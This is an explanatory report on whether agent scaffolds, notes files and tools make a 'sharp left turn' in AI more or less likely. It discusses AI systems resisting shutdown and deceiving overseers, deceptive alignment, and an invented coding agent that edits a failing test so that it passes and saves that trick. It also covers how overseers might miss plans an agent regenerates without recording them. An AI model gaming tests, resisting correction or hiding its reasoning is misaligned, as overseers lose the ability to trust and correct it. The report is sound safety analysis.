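# Whether AI capability outside the model's weights strengthens or weakens the sharp left turn argument

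## The sharp left turn argument and what it means for capability to sit outside the weights

In writing on AI safety, a sharp left turn is a hypothetical transition in which an AI system's capabilities generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including accepting correction from them. Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument for expecting such a transition in *A central AI alignment problem* in June 2022. Byrnes (2025) notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that the post elaborated a point from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. The debate has continued since then, mostly on internet forums. LessWrong's index page *Sharp Left Turn* lists two dozen posts, the latest from March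 2026.

Much of what AI agents can do now comes from notes, tools, code and search that developers add around a model whose weights stay fixed while it works. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this shift and judges that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the environment around a model rather than the model itself. This judgment is based on a large literature, but the paper doesn't quantify it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, though these include further training as well as extra computation at run time. Whether capability outside the weights makes a sharp left turn more or less likely depends on what exactly the argument claims.

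### The argument as Soares stated it

Soares expects that some team will eventually obtain an AI whose abilities generalize well enough, and far enough beyond its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Such a system could threaten the whole world largely on its own. Nobody would need to train it for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without many generations of natural selection against bad rocket engineers.

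Soares's explanation of why alignment would drop out at that point begins with the claim that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many starting points, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Video games, chemistry problems and negotiations have little in common on the surface, but all of them reward accurate beliefs and workable plans, so very different kinds of training lead an AI to the same ways of thinking. Soares adds that these ways of thinking have a simple underlying logical structure. He compares it to arithmetic, which explains what happens whenever people pool their apples and divide them up again. A learner who has arithmetic slightly wrong will run into trouble everywhere, and the trouble will always push them toward the correct version.

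The attractor well for capability doesn't fix the system's goal, which Soares calls a free parameter. Skill at planning is as useful for cornering a market as for curing a disease. If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, the bridge will fall whatever it was for, but building with steel won't reveal that the engineer has the wrong purpose. Only the developers' training signal pushes an AI toward the goals they prefer, and Soares sees no similarly strong attractor toward those goals.

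Soares thinks growing capability damages alignment rather than just leaving it unchanged. A capable planner can see that it will achieve very little once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. That reason conflicts with the habit of permitting shutdown that developers trained into it earlier. Soares expects the habit to disappear, much as a person's old mistakes in arithmetic disappear once the person learns to calculate properly. He expects the same of trained habits of caution and restraint.

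He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking carries over to the new domains because accurate belief is part of the attractor, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and the system begins to resist and, where useful, to deceive. At that point, two problems in particular become hard for OpenMind: pointing a capable system at a chosen goal, and keeping it corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

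Soares's main support is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. It did so by giving them hunger and a liking for sex, drives that served fitness well enough in the ancestral environment, though no ape could have reasoned about fitness itself. Humans later became able to reason about it, but they kept their enjoyment of good food and invented condoms instead of starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. On Soares's reading, capability generalized and the "alignment" of humans with the process that made them did not. He also uses the case as evidence that the change can be abrupt, since humans with machines far surpassed other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity within a very short time by evolutionary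 standards. The analogy rests on a single case and remains in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat it in chapter four of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* recounts, while Pope (2023) rejects it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

The capability Soares has in mind is the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. His argument does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become better at redesigning itself. He allows that a sharp left turn could happen that way, but points out that humans outstripped the other animals with hardly any understanding of their own minds.

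One comment on Soares's post points out a weakness in the argument. Even if accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals both have a simple structure, it doesn't follow that an AI will acquire them at about the same time. The commenter imagines someone before the industrial revolution who reasons that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, and people will soon command enormous amounts of energy, people will also soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premises are true, but the conclusion fails because even an enormous amount of energy makes very little matter. If scientific skill likewise arrives well before a stubborn pursuit of goals, developers could make use of the period in which very capable systems still accept shutdown.

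Observing present systems does not easily settle this. Soares says he will not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects systems before the turn to do better and better on such measures. He concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. AI systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a turn might also change it, but he does not specify the thresholds. Judging whether the argument applies to a given kind of AI therefore requires looking at how that AI gains its capabilities and what happens to its alignment as it does so.

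### Three claims

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into three claims.

Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that some AI system will achieve impressive results in domains nobody optimized it for during training, without domain-specific tuning. The argument depends on generalization because no developer is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it must have got the ability from elsewhere. Krakovna and her co-authors include two optional additions that make the threat worse. Capabilities in different domains might all generalize at the same time, and they might do so in a sudden jump instead of gradually.

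Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition because they were suited to earlier versions of the technology. The new version either gets its capability in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level in the same way as before, and the techniques no longer apply to it.

Claim 3 is that humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens. They may fail to notice the transition, because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention, or they may notice it but not make enough progress on alignment in time.

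In its full form, the threat needs all three claims to be true. Without far-reaching capabilities, the system isn't dangerous. If the old alignment techniques keep working, the capable system is aligned, and if people can intervene, they can repair what the techniques missed. But each claim can also be partly true. According to a later note on the post by Krakovna and colleagues, the broader case for catastrophic risk from AI doesn't need the sudden jump or the strong version of claim 2. It only needs alignment techniques to fail in some way as systems grow more powerful, for instance because the tools for inspecting a model miss deceptive reasoning. So evidence against an abrupt, total failure of alignment would weaken the sharp left turn argument, but much of the risk would remain.

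Their list of ways claim 1 could come true already includes capability outside the trained network. An AI might find a way to learn that outpaces its training procedure, for example by writing documents to itself or searching over prompts. It might have access to a memory in which its knowledge grows until it reaches a critical point, and alignment schemes might appear to work until then. Or its developers might try to restrict its memory and fail, because its outputs change things in the world and later come back to it as inputs. These were speculations about future systems in 2022, but agents that keep notes for themselves are now common.

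The following sections cover how such external capability affects each claim. The effect on claim 1 depends on how much it adds to what a model can do, and whether the additions build on one another. The effect on claim 2 depends on whether earlier training and testing still cover the system after the material around the model has changed, and whether the system's behaviour stays aligned. The effect on claim 3 depends on whether people can read that material and reverse the changes in time.

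### Inside and outside the weights

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns text into a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine the results of the arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the same network can produce "Paris" with one set of weights and nonsense with another.

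Gradient descent is the training procedure that sets the weights. Let L(w) be the model's measured error on a batch of examples when its weights are w. The gradient ∇L(w) records, for every single weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. One step of the procedure then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the model answers "Lyon", a step makes "Paris" slightly more probable next time. Practitioners usually compute the gradient on a small random sample of the data at each step and speak of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning the same machinery raises a reward instead of lowering an error. A training pass is a round of such updates in which developers can reward behaviour that they want and penalize behaviour that they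 do not want. Models learn to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests largely through passes of this kind.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The external layer includes everything that adds to what the model can do from then on without changing the weights.

Its simplest ingredient is the text the model receives. A model doing in-context learning picks up a pattern from its input and applies it immediately. For example, if a prompt shows three dates rewritten from the style "7 October 2026" to "2026-10-07", the model rewrites a fourth in the same way. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time.

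A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, feeds it context and acts on its outputs. For example, a scaffold might pass a bug report to the model, run the command the model proposes, return the result, and repeat until the software works. Early scaffolds such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI did little more than run a language model in a loop with a task list, a memory and, in some cases, web access, but they could sustain activity that a single prompt could not. People who run benchmarks often call their scaffold a harness. Zhou and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean the whole environment in which the model runs, including its permissions, safety checks and points for human approval.

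Tools are programs or services that the model can call through the scaffold. A model that is unreliable at multiplying long numbers can write a line of Python and get the exact product from the interpreter.

External memory is text, code or data that an agent stores and reads back in later steps or sessions. For example, an agent might note on Monday that the test server listens on port 8081, then read the note in a fresh session on Friday and connect at the first attempt. Zhou and colleagues distinguish several kinds of content, including the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, and general lessons drawn from many runs. Reflexion, for example, has the model write reflections on its failed attempts and keeps them for the next try. When a pattern in such records becomes an explicit procedure for reuse, Zhou and colleagues call it a skill rather than memory. This is a considerable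 change, because an agent that reads a record of what once worked must still judge whether it applies again, whereas a procedure specifies what to do.

The reviewers explain the benefit with an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces a hard task, recalling twelve items, with an easy one, reading them, without improving the shopper's memory. Their software example is an agent that must add a feature to a large code base, run the tests and submit the result for review. On its own, the model has to keep the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. With stored project notes, written procedures and well-defined tools, the same model faces an easier problem.

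The remaining ingredient is inference-time search, generating many candidate answers or plans while the model is in use and selecting among them. A scaffold might request twenty different fixes for a bug and keep the one that passes the tests. The Tree of Thoughts method applies this to partial lines of reasoning, exploring several and dropping the poor ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a related technique, inference-time scaling, in which the model uses more computing power to produce intermediate steps before its final answer. They report particularly large gains from it on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Part of that gain comes from the weights, since developers train models to make good use of the intermediate steps. The results of a search are lost when it ends unless the scaffold or the model saves them.

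### A notation and an example

The pair (w, e) represents the whole system, where w is the fixed weights and e is the external layer. This notation is specific to this report. The external layer changes over time, so e₀ is the layer when developers test the system and eₜ is the layer at a later time t. Developers therefore test (w, e₀), while the system running later is (w, eₜ).

The step from one moment to the next goes as follows. The scaffold selects some of eₜ and places it in the model's context. The model, with its weights w, produces an action aₜ, which might be a command, a message or a new note. The action has some result rₜ, such as an error message or a passed test. The scaffold then stores whatever the action or its own rules call for, and this gives the next external layer:

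eₜ₊₁ = U(eₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

Here U is the rule the scaffold uses to update its stores. In gradient descent, every change to w depends on L, a measure of error that developers chose. U does not have to include such a measure. Developers can build in a check, such as a filter on what the agent may write down, but the system will run and gain capability without one. The scaffold's code is also part of e, so an agent with permission to edit that code can change U as well.

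In practice, w and e are not always cleanly separate. Zhou and colleagues mention a memory system, MemVerse, that periodically condenses an agent's experience into small neural components, so an external layer can contain trained weights of its own. A system also has instructions, tools and permissions on its first day, so e₀ is not empty. And developers replace their models every few months. If a company replaces w with a newer w′ and lets its agents keep their notes, the result is the pair (w′, eₜ), which may differ in both parts from anything the developers tested.

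In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent whose weights never change. The agent keeps a notes file, empty on the first day, which it reads at the start of each task and may add to at the end. In the first weeks it saves several scripts, including one that sets up the project on a new machine and one that finds the cause of a common crash, and its work gets faster. Then, on one task, a test keeps failing. After several attempts at a fix, the agent edits the test to expect the wrong answer, the scaffold reports that all tests pass, and the task closes as a success. The agent writes down what worked, so after a month the file contains useful scripts and also the lesson that editing the tests makes a task pass. In the notation, the company tested (w, e₀), with an empty file, and is now running (w, e₃₀), where the subscript counts days.

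The example could weaken the sharp left turn argument, because the new capability and the bad lesson are both in a file that people can read, search and edit from outside the model. It could also strengthen the argument, because both arrived after testing ended, without a training pass that could have aligned or tested them.

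## The case that capability outside the weights weakens the argument

In 2023, when Auto-GPT and similar scaffolds were new, several AI safety writers welcomed them. They thought a given level of ability was less dangerous when much of it came from readable text and ordinary code than when all of it came from a larger or more heavily trained network.

### Christiano on language model agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation group ARC Evals, defended this view in a 2023 post on whether researchers should publish what they learn about the abilities of language models. Publishing might help others build better agents, and Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would be good for safety on balance.

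Christiano describes a language model agent as a set of calls to a model, each of which handles a task people can understand and passes on its result in a form they can understand. He points out that a person who understood Auto-GPT's goal would rate each of its steps highly, because the model guesses at each step what a person would do. Nobody has to express the goal as a number for the system to maximize. Maximizing such a number can lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. He thought agents might become about as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

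At a fixed level of capability, Christiano would also rather have an elaborate agent around a small model than a simple agent around a large one. If the scaffold contributes more of the capability, a weaker model is enough to reach the same level, and he expects weaker models to carry less risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. He links this risk to the complexity of whatever training optimizes as a single unit, and that unit stays small when an agent's parts communicate through interfaces that people designed. Splitting up the work also lets overseers see what the system is doing and gives them more places to step in.

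Christiano also saw a danger in neglecting agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump in what AI can do. He calls this unused potential an overhang. Early work on agents would use it up gradually. His rough guess was that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth about as much as the day lost in 2023. He was therefore ambivalent about the overhang argument on its own, and the readability of agents tipped him toward approval. Even so, he would not have recommended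 speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

An overhang could produce the sudden jump that would make claim 1 of the sharp left turn argument worse, without any change to the weights. Christiano warned that if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold, by far the most important task would be to notice this and slow down progress past GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

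### Goals and beliefs stored as text

In the same year, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed a similar view into a detailed argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) populated with agents built on a language model. Each agent starts with a short written backstory. A program records what the agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream", and the model scores these memories for importance and picks out the ones that matter at the moment. The model also draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, and the program adds both to the stream. One agent, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing, and by the evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

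The argument depends on how the program uses these sentences. When Sam Moore's file contains the goal of winning the election, the program gives the model that sentence as the thing to plan for, so it works as the agent's goal. The program supplies other sentences as facts to plan with, so they work as the agent's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the architecture fixes these roles. Anyone who reads the files can therefore find out what the agent is trying to do and how it intends to do it. The argument requires only that such an agent behaves as though it has beliefs and desires, not that it really has them.

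They then apply this to three known difficulties in alignment. One is reward misspecification, where the reward that developers write down fails to capture what they want. Researchers tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. The developer of a language agent can instead write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model such as GPT-4 can already distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

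Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. In one experiment, a system learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. When the experimenters moved it to levels with many keys and few chests, it kept gathering keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only the keys it needs, because its instructions can state that opening chests is the goal and keys are a means.

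On uninterpretability, they concede that the network inside a language agent remains as opaque as any other. They reply that people explain one another's behaviour by appeal to reasons, without inspecting neurons, and that a written plan means an agent's behaviour can be explained in the same way.

The weak point is the model's own training. The goal no longer depends on a reward function, but the model's readiness to understand and follow an English instruction still does, because developers trained it with rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, as an example of goal misgeneralization because it explained how to steal without getting caught. An agent built on that model would inherit the flaw however clearly someone wrote its goal. Their argument is more convincing for failures that come from an ambiguous goal than for failures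 that come from the model itself.

### Testing the numbers

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate that language agents should lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by "approximately one order of magnitude", or about tenfold. They start from a 2021 analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, which they use to break the risk into four steps. Everything is conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for them means an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans toward a wide range of goals. It must first be much harder to build such systems so that they rarely seek power than to build equally capable ones without that safeguard (probability 0.4). Some systems must then meet inputs that set off power-seeking (0.65). The power-seeking must grow until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and the result must count as an existential catastrophe (0.95).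 Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the total is their product:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". In one example they read these words as a tenfold cut and a halving:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

The risk falls from 10% to 0.05%, a factor of 200. A second, more cautious example, with cuts of a half and a quarter, gives 1.9%, a factor of about five. The headline figure, a tenfold reduction, lies between these results and much closer to the second. It requires each "very substantial" cut to be between 55% and 64%, depending on how one reads "moderately".

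But multiplying the cuts together probably exaggerates the benefit. The third probability covers only cases in which language agents have proved hard to align and have started to seek power. In many of those cases, the readable text would have failed to control or reveal what the model was doing, so overseers who read it would be less likely to catch the problem. Someone who accepts a tenfold cut at the first step should still expect a smaller one at the third.

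The estimate also depends on how likely developers are to build AGI in this form. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their revised probabilities already take this into account. Let q be the probability that AGI consists of language agents of the safe kind, and r the risk in that case. If the risk otherwise stays at 10%, then

total risk = q × r + (1 − q) × 0.10

Even if safe language agents carried no risk, q would have to reach 0.9 for the total to fall to 1%. If q is 0.5, the total falls only by about half. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect q to be high because they think that language agents plan better than rival designs and are easier to instruct, that companies, governments and consumers prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits will attract investment. These are forecasts about the AI industry, and the tenfold figure depends on them at least as much as on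 the architecture.

### Where an agent's agency comes from

An essay on the future of language models, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, reaches a similar view by comparing two ways to turn a language model into an agent. Finetuning is further training that adjusts the weights for success at some task, and it can select for a model that pursues goals. A scaffold can instead supply the goal explicitly, collect the model's plans and carry them out. (A model may also imitate a person who has goals, but the author treats this as a side issue.)

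The essay presents agency from finetuning as frightening because developers would not know what goals the finetuning had produced. With a scaffold, they can read the goal, the sub-goals and the reasoning that connects them, and they can change the goal by rewriting it. The essay calls this transparency by construction. This transparency would not be reliable if the scaffold used a model already finetuned into an agent, because such a model might have reasons to misrepresent its thoughts.

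The author would therefore use finetuning to make a model's answers honest and helpful, but not to make the model effective at achieving things in the world. The same caution applies to scaffolds. If developers automatically search through thousands of scaffolds and keep whichever scores best on one fixed task, the chosen scaffold may be good at pursuing an aim that appears nowhere in its messages.

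This last point limits the whole case, because a selection process can work on the external layer too. Capability outside the weights is therefore not automatically safe. The coding agent in the earlier example kept its lesson about editing the tests because the trick had made a task pass. That lesson was at least in plain English, but a longer search over code and prompts might produce something much harder to recognize.

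### What follows for the three claims

Capability in the external layer can still generalize far, so claim 1 stands. But its growth is easier to trace, because every gain enters through the update rule as a new note, script or tool, and a log records when it arrived. If the coding agent gets faster in its second week, its owners can see that a crash-finding script appeared on day nine and run the agent with and without it to measure its effect. A new ability in the weights leaves no such record, and developers discover it by testing for it.

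However, visible increments can be large. The essay on language models points out that a scaffold could in principle implement any conventional AI program, so the model inside places no natural limit on what the whole system can do. Models might also help write better scaffolds, which would then help write even better ones. The author guesses that this process would not accelerate out of control, but admits having little basis for the guess.

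Capability outside the weights affects claim 2 more directly. Soares treats the system's goal as a free parameter, but in a language agent, people set part of that goal by writing it down. And if capability grows entirely in e, the weights that hold the trained habit of accepting shutdown stay the same. That removes one way for alignment to fail, but it could still fail because the same weights may produce different behaviour when the agent's notes change.

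External capability should do the most to weaken claim 3, that people can't intervene. Suppose the developers tested (w, e₀), kept a copy of e₀, and now dislike what (w, eₜ) is doing. They can delete eₜ and restore the copy. Since w never changed, the result is exactly (w, e₀), the system they tested. They can do this without understanding what went wrong or looking inside the network.

Developers who save copies of a model's weights during training can go back to an earlier version in the same way. In the external layer, people can also undo part of a change. For example, the coding agent's owners can delete the line about editing tests and keep all the useful scripts. This is harder to do in weights, where, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, a single artificial neuron may store information about both dogs and cars.

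This argument from reversibility has limits. Deleting the notes does not repair tests the agent has already edited or recall messages it has sent. An agent with wide permissions may have left copies of its notes in places the developers don't check. If the developers have since replaced the model, restoring the old notes gives (w′, e₀), which nobody has tested. Restoring the notes removes useful capability along with harmful capability, so a company that depends on its agents will be reluctant to do it on slight evidence. Returning to (w, e₀) also leaves in place any harmful disposition in w that the original tests missed.

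### Objections and replies

The most common objection at the time was that developers would not keep building agents this way. A critic of Christiano's post replied that Auto-GPT did not really work and that the fastest route to good agents was reinforcement learning on whole tasks in complicated environments. In this approach, called end-to-end training, the reward depends on the final result, and the steps in between can take any form that produces it. The critic expected the resulting agents to be very hard to audit or align, with more of their reasoning hidden inside the network.

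Christiano answered that models already did much better when they worked through a problem in text before answering, and that they had learned to do this by copying human reasoning. He predicted that the advantage of written reasoning and tools over immediate answers would keep growing, and that models trained end to end would still use steps that people could at least superficially follow. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance, probably less than training models to follow instructions.

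Another worry was that readable designs would lose in competition even if some developers preferred them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may do worse at tasks that need practical know-how or experimentation, and that this would draw money into reinforcement learning. They suggest a hybrid in which separate modules learn narrow skills by reinforcement while the planning stays in text. The essay on language models considers Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation have repeatedly overtaken designs built on human knowledge. The essay responds that developers could spend the extra computation on searching among scaffolds that people can read, and could accept some loss of efficiency for transparency.

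Christiano doubted that written reasoning alone would stay competitive. He planned to use it to improve performance and then train the model on the results. He favoured process-based reinforcement learning for that training, in which an overseer judges each proposed action and the reward does not depend on the action's outcome. This would give developers the training pass that external capability otherwise lacks, but it would also move the capability into the weights, where they could no longer remove it by deleting a file. His case for agents therefore supports the argument from reversibility less than it first appears to.

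When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that people would train models specifically to act as agents, and that such systems might well be more useful or profitable. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper identifies a kind of architecture with better safety properties, without guaranteeing safety, and that the existence of worse architectures doesn't undermine that claim. This is a fair defence of the comparison between architectures, but not of the tenfold estimate, which requires the safer kind to become the usual one.

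Another objection is that the English text a scaffold stores could mean the opposite of what it appears to mean. A reader on LessWrong imagined altering the scaffold BabyAGI so that it writes the opposite of each task in its task file and reverses it again on retrieval. The paper's defence was that anyone who examines the scaffold's code can still work out how to translate the file.

That works for a reversal that a programmer wrote into the code, but not if the model has learned to treat some phrase in an unexpected way, because the translation is then in the weights. The scaffold determines which sentences reach the model, but their role after that depends on the weights.

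Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a future model, GPT-10, that has unexpectedly developed goals of its own. They think it would struggle to pursue them through a language agent. Nobody would have told it that its answers were driving an agent. Its weights also don't change during use, so it could keep a long-term plan going only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

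A commenter disputed both points. They argued that a capable model could easily infer from its prompt that it was part of an agent, for instance if the prompt listed the ideas it would have tried first and explained why each had failed. They also argued that the model would not have to store a plan if similar circumstances always led it to the same one, because it could work the plan out again each time and leave no record. Models in most agents no longer need to make the first inference, since a model that calls tools has to receive a description of them. The second objection is more serious for reversibility, because deleting every note would not stop the model from regenerating the plan from its weights.

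In the journal version of their paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to a referee's question about situations unlike anything in the training data, which is where a sharp left turn would take place. They imagine a language agent mining the seabed from a submersible, out of contact with its overseers, when it discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They concede a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a human might do the same. They expect its behaviour to remain interpretable because it would still write out its reasons. But while the agent was out of contact, nobody could read those reasons in time to stop it.

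### Developments since 2023

The critics were right about reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written a few months after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, notes that reinforcement learning appears to have been a key part of o1's development. Its concern is only with reinforcement learning that greatly increases the model's own ability, not with scaffolds that call a language model many times. The essay on language models made the same distinction in 2023, and developers had since begun to use this kind of reinforcement learning. Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would matter little now looks wrong, and his forecast about reward hacking assumed agents that were not trained this way.

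His prediction about readable steps has held up better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) observes that when models think out loud, their performance improves and more of the relevant computation takes place in natural language. A talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, describes this as luck, since ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to be black-box networks whose goals and plans nobody could read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that current models have difficulty controlling their written reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide things there.

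Neither Christiano nor the two philosophers appear to have published a revised estimate in 2025 or 2026. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Whether readable designs can stay competitive has become a policy question. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information on how much their architectures let a model reason, or copies of it communicate, without the reasoning or messages appearing in the text.

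## The case that it strengthens the argument

In 2022, Soares followed his original post with another, arguing that most plans for aligning AI left the sharp left turn unaddressed. He wrote much of it as conversations with imagined versions of other researchers, and warned that he might be misrepresenting their plans. Two of these conversations concern where an AI's capability comes from, and Soares expected much of it to come from somewhere other than training. That description fits an agent that builds up notes, scripts and tools while its weights stay fixed.

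### Gains that training did not supply

One of the plans is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). While developers train a powerful AI, they also train a second system to report what the AI knows, including whether it has begun to contemplate deception. A third system uses these reports to expose bad behaviour so that gradient descent can remove it. Soares objects that after a sharp left turn the AI's recent gains "might not have come from gradient descent". He again compares the AI to humans, whose technological knowledge accumulated in their culture and not in their genes. If the AI's gains also came from outside gradient descent, developers could not correct the bad behaviour by exposing it to gradients, or at least not easily and quickly.

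Suppose the owners of the coding agent described earlier want to stop it from editing tests. Gradient descent can do this only if the model produces the behaviour during training and L penalises it. Neither happened during the month the agent spent filling its notes file. A training pass on (w, e₀) might achieve little, because an agent with an empty file may rarely edit a test. The owners could load the full file and train on (w, e₃₀) instead, but they would first have to know that the file contained something worth training against, and by the time they finished, the agent would have written more notes. Correction through the weights is still possible, but it comes late, which is about as much as Soares claims.

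The other conversation is with an imagined Vivek Hebbar, who points out that every gradient step can teach an AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about what its developers value. If the developers' measure of success were exactly right, they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training. He thinks an intelligence can "snowball" down certain slopes, gaining a great deal of capability and no alignment. In this report's notation, L can score both lessons, but U need not score either.

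Soares also expects an AI's concepts to become unreadable to the system that reports on the AI. He imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learn to decode what the animals see. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can no longer learn much with their tools. The same could happen with an agent's notes, because a file in plain English is of limited use to an overseer who does not understand the ideas in it.

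A commenter on Soares's original post connects his argument to notes files, which Soares did not have in mind. The commenter finds learning without gradient descent much easier to imagine now, because a language model can save knowledge, code and strategies for managing its own thinking to a database. They compare the effect to a change of values inside the model, except that it happens in the model's "extended cognition". Philosophers use this term for the idea that a notebook someone relies on can be part of their thinking.

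More recent writing discusses the problem under the name of continual learning. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. A keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), warns that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single, unchanging base model and do not suit one that keeps changing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the problem as a loss of "last-mover advantage". At present, developers can apply safety training after a model has acquired its abilities, which makes that training the last influence on its behaviour. If the agent keeps learning during deployment, its own experience will continue to shape its behaviour after safety training ends.

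### Byrnes's three ingredients

Soares's comparison with culture leaves open what a system needs to keep gaining capability without further training. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* gives a detailed answer. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, also improves the longer it trains, but it relies on a built-in simulator that recognizes checkmate without error. A proof assistant such as Lean can do the same job in formal mathematics by checking whether a proof is correct, but humans built modern mathematics without one.

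Byrnes attributes this kind of progress to three ingredients. Generation produces new variations, selection keeps those that work better, and open-ended accumulation builds further variations on earlier successes. Biological evolution has all three, and so does science, where researchers propose ideas, discard the bad ones and start the next project from what remains.

A learner can select ideas by testing them against new evidence from outside, or by judging whether they are plausible, elegant and consistent with what it already knows. Byrnes calls the second method "discernment". Evolution has no discernment and relies on enormous numbers of trials, while mathematicians without proof assistants rely on discernment alone. Most human progress uses both. Discernment matters for AI because perfect external tests exist for chess and formal proofs but not for economics, military strategy or running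 a business. Discernment can also improve with practice, even when no external test is available.

This affects how easily people could follow an AI's progress. Pope suggested that an AI could outpace human science by gathering new data very quickly, which implies that an observer could track its progress by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense". Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and the data for a discovery often already exists in published papers that nobody has analysed well. If he is right, counting the additions in an agent's log would be a poor way to measure its progress.

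Pope had also argued that AI will not make a leap like humanity's, because humans pass on far more to one another than other animals do, and language models already absorb human knowledge on that scale. Byrnes replies that this covers only one of three ingredients, the generation and transmission of ideas, and leaves out selection and accumulation. An AI with only the first can keep up with human knowledge and add to it at the margin, especially if people do the selecting, but one with all three could go arbitrarily far beyond it.

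Writing in early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full set to any significant degree. In his view they lacked selection that accumulates, though he did not deny that they had some discernment, since a chatbot can give a decent opinion on whether an idea is plausible. A person can permanently discard a belief after noticing that it makes no sense, and a scientific community can delete a refuted idea from the next edition of its textbooks. A language model could accumulate such corrections only within its context window or during training. Byrnes considered the context window far more limited than weight updates, and training partly tied to what humans already know. He added that the situation might change at any moment.

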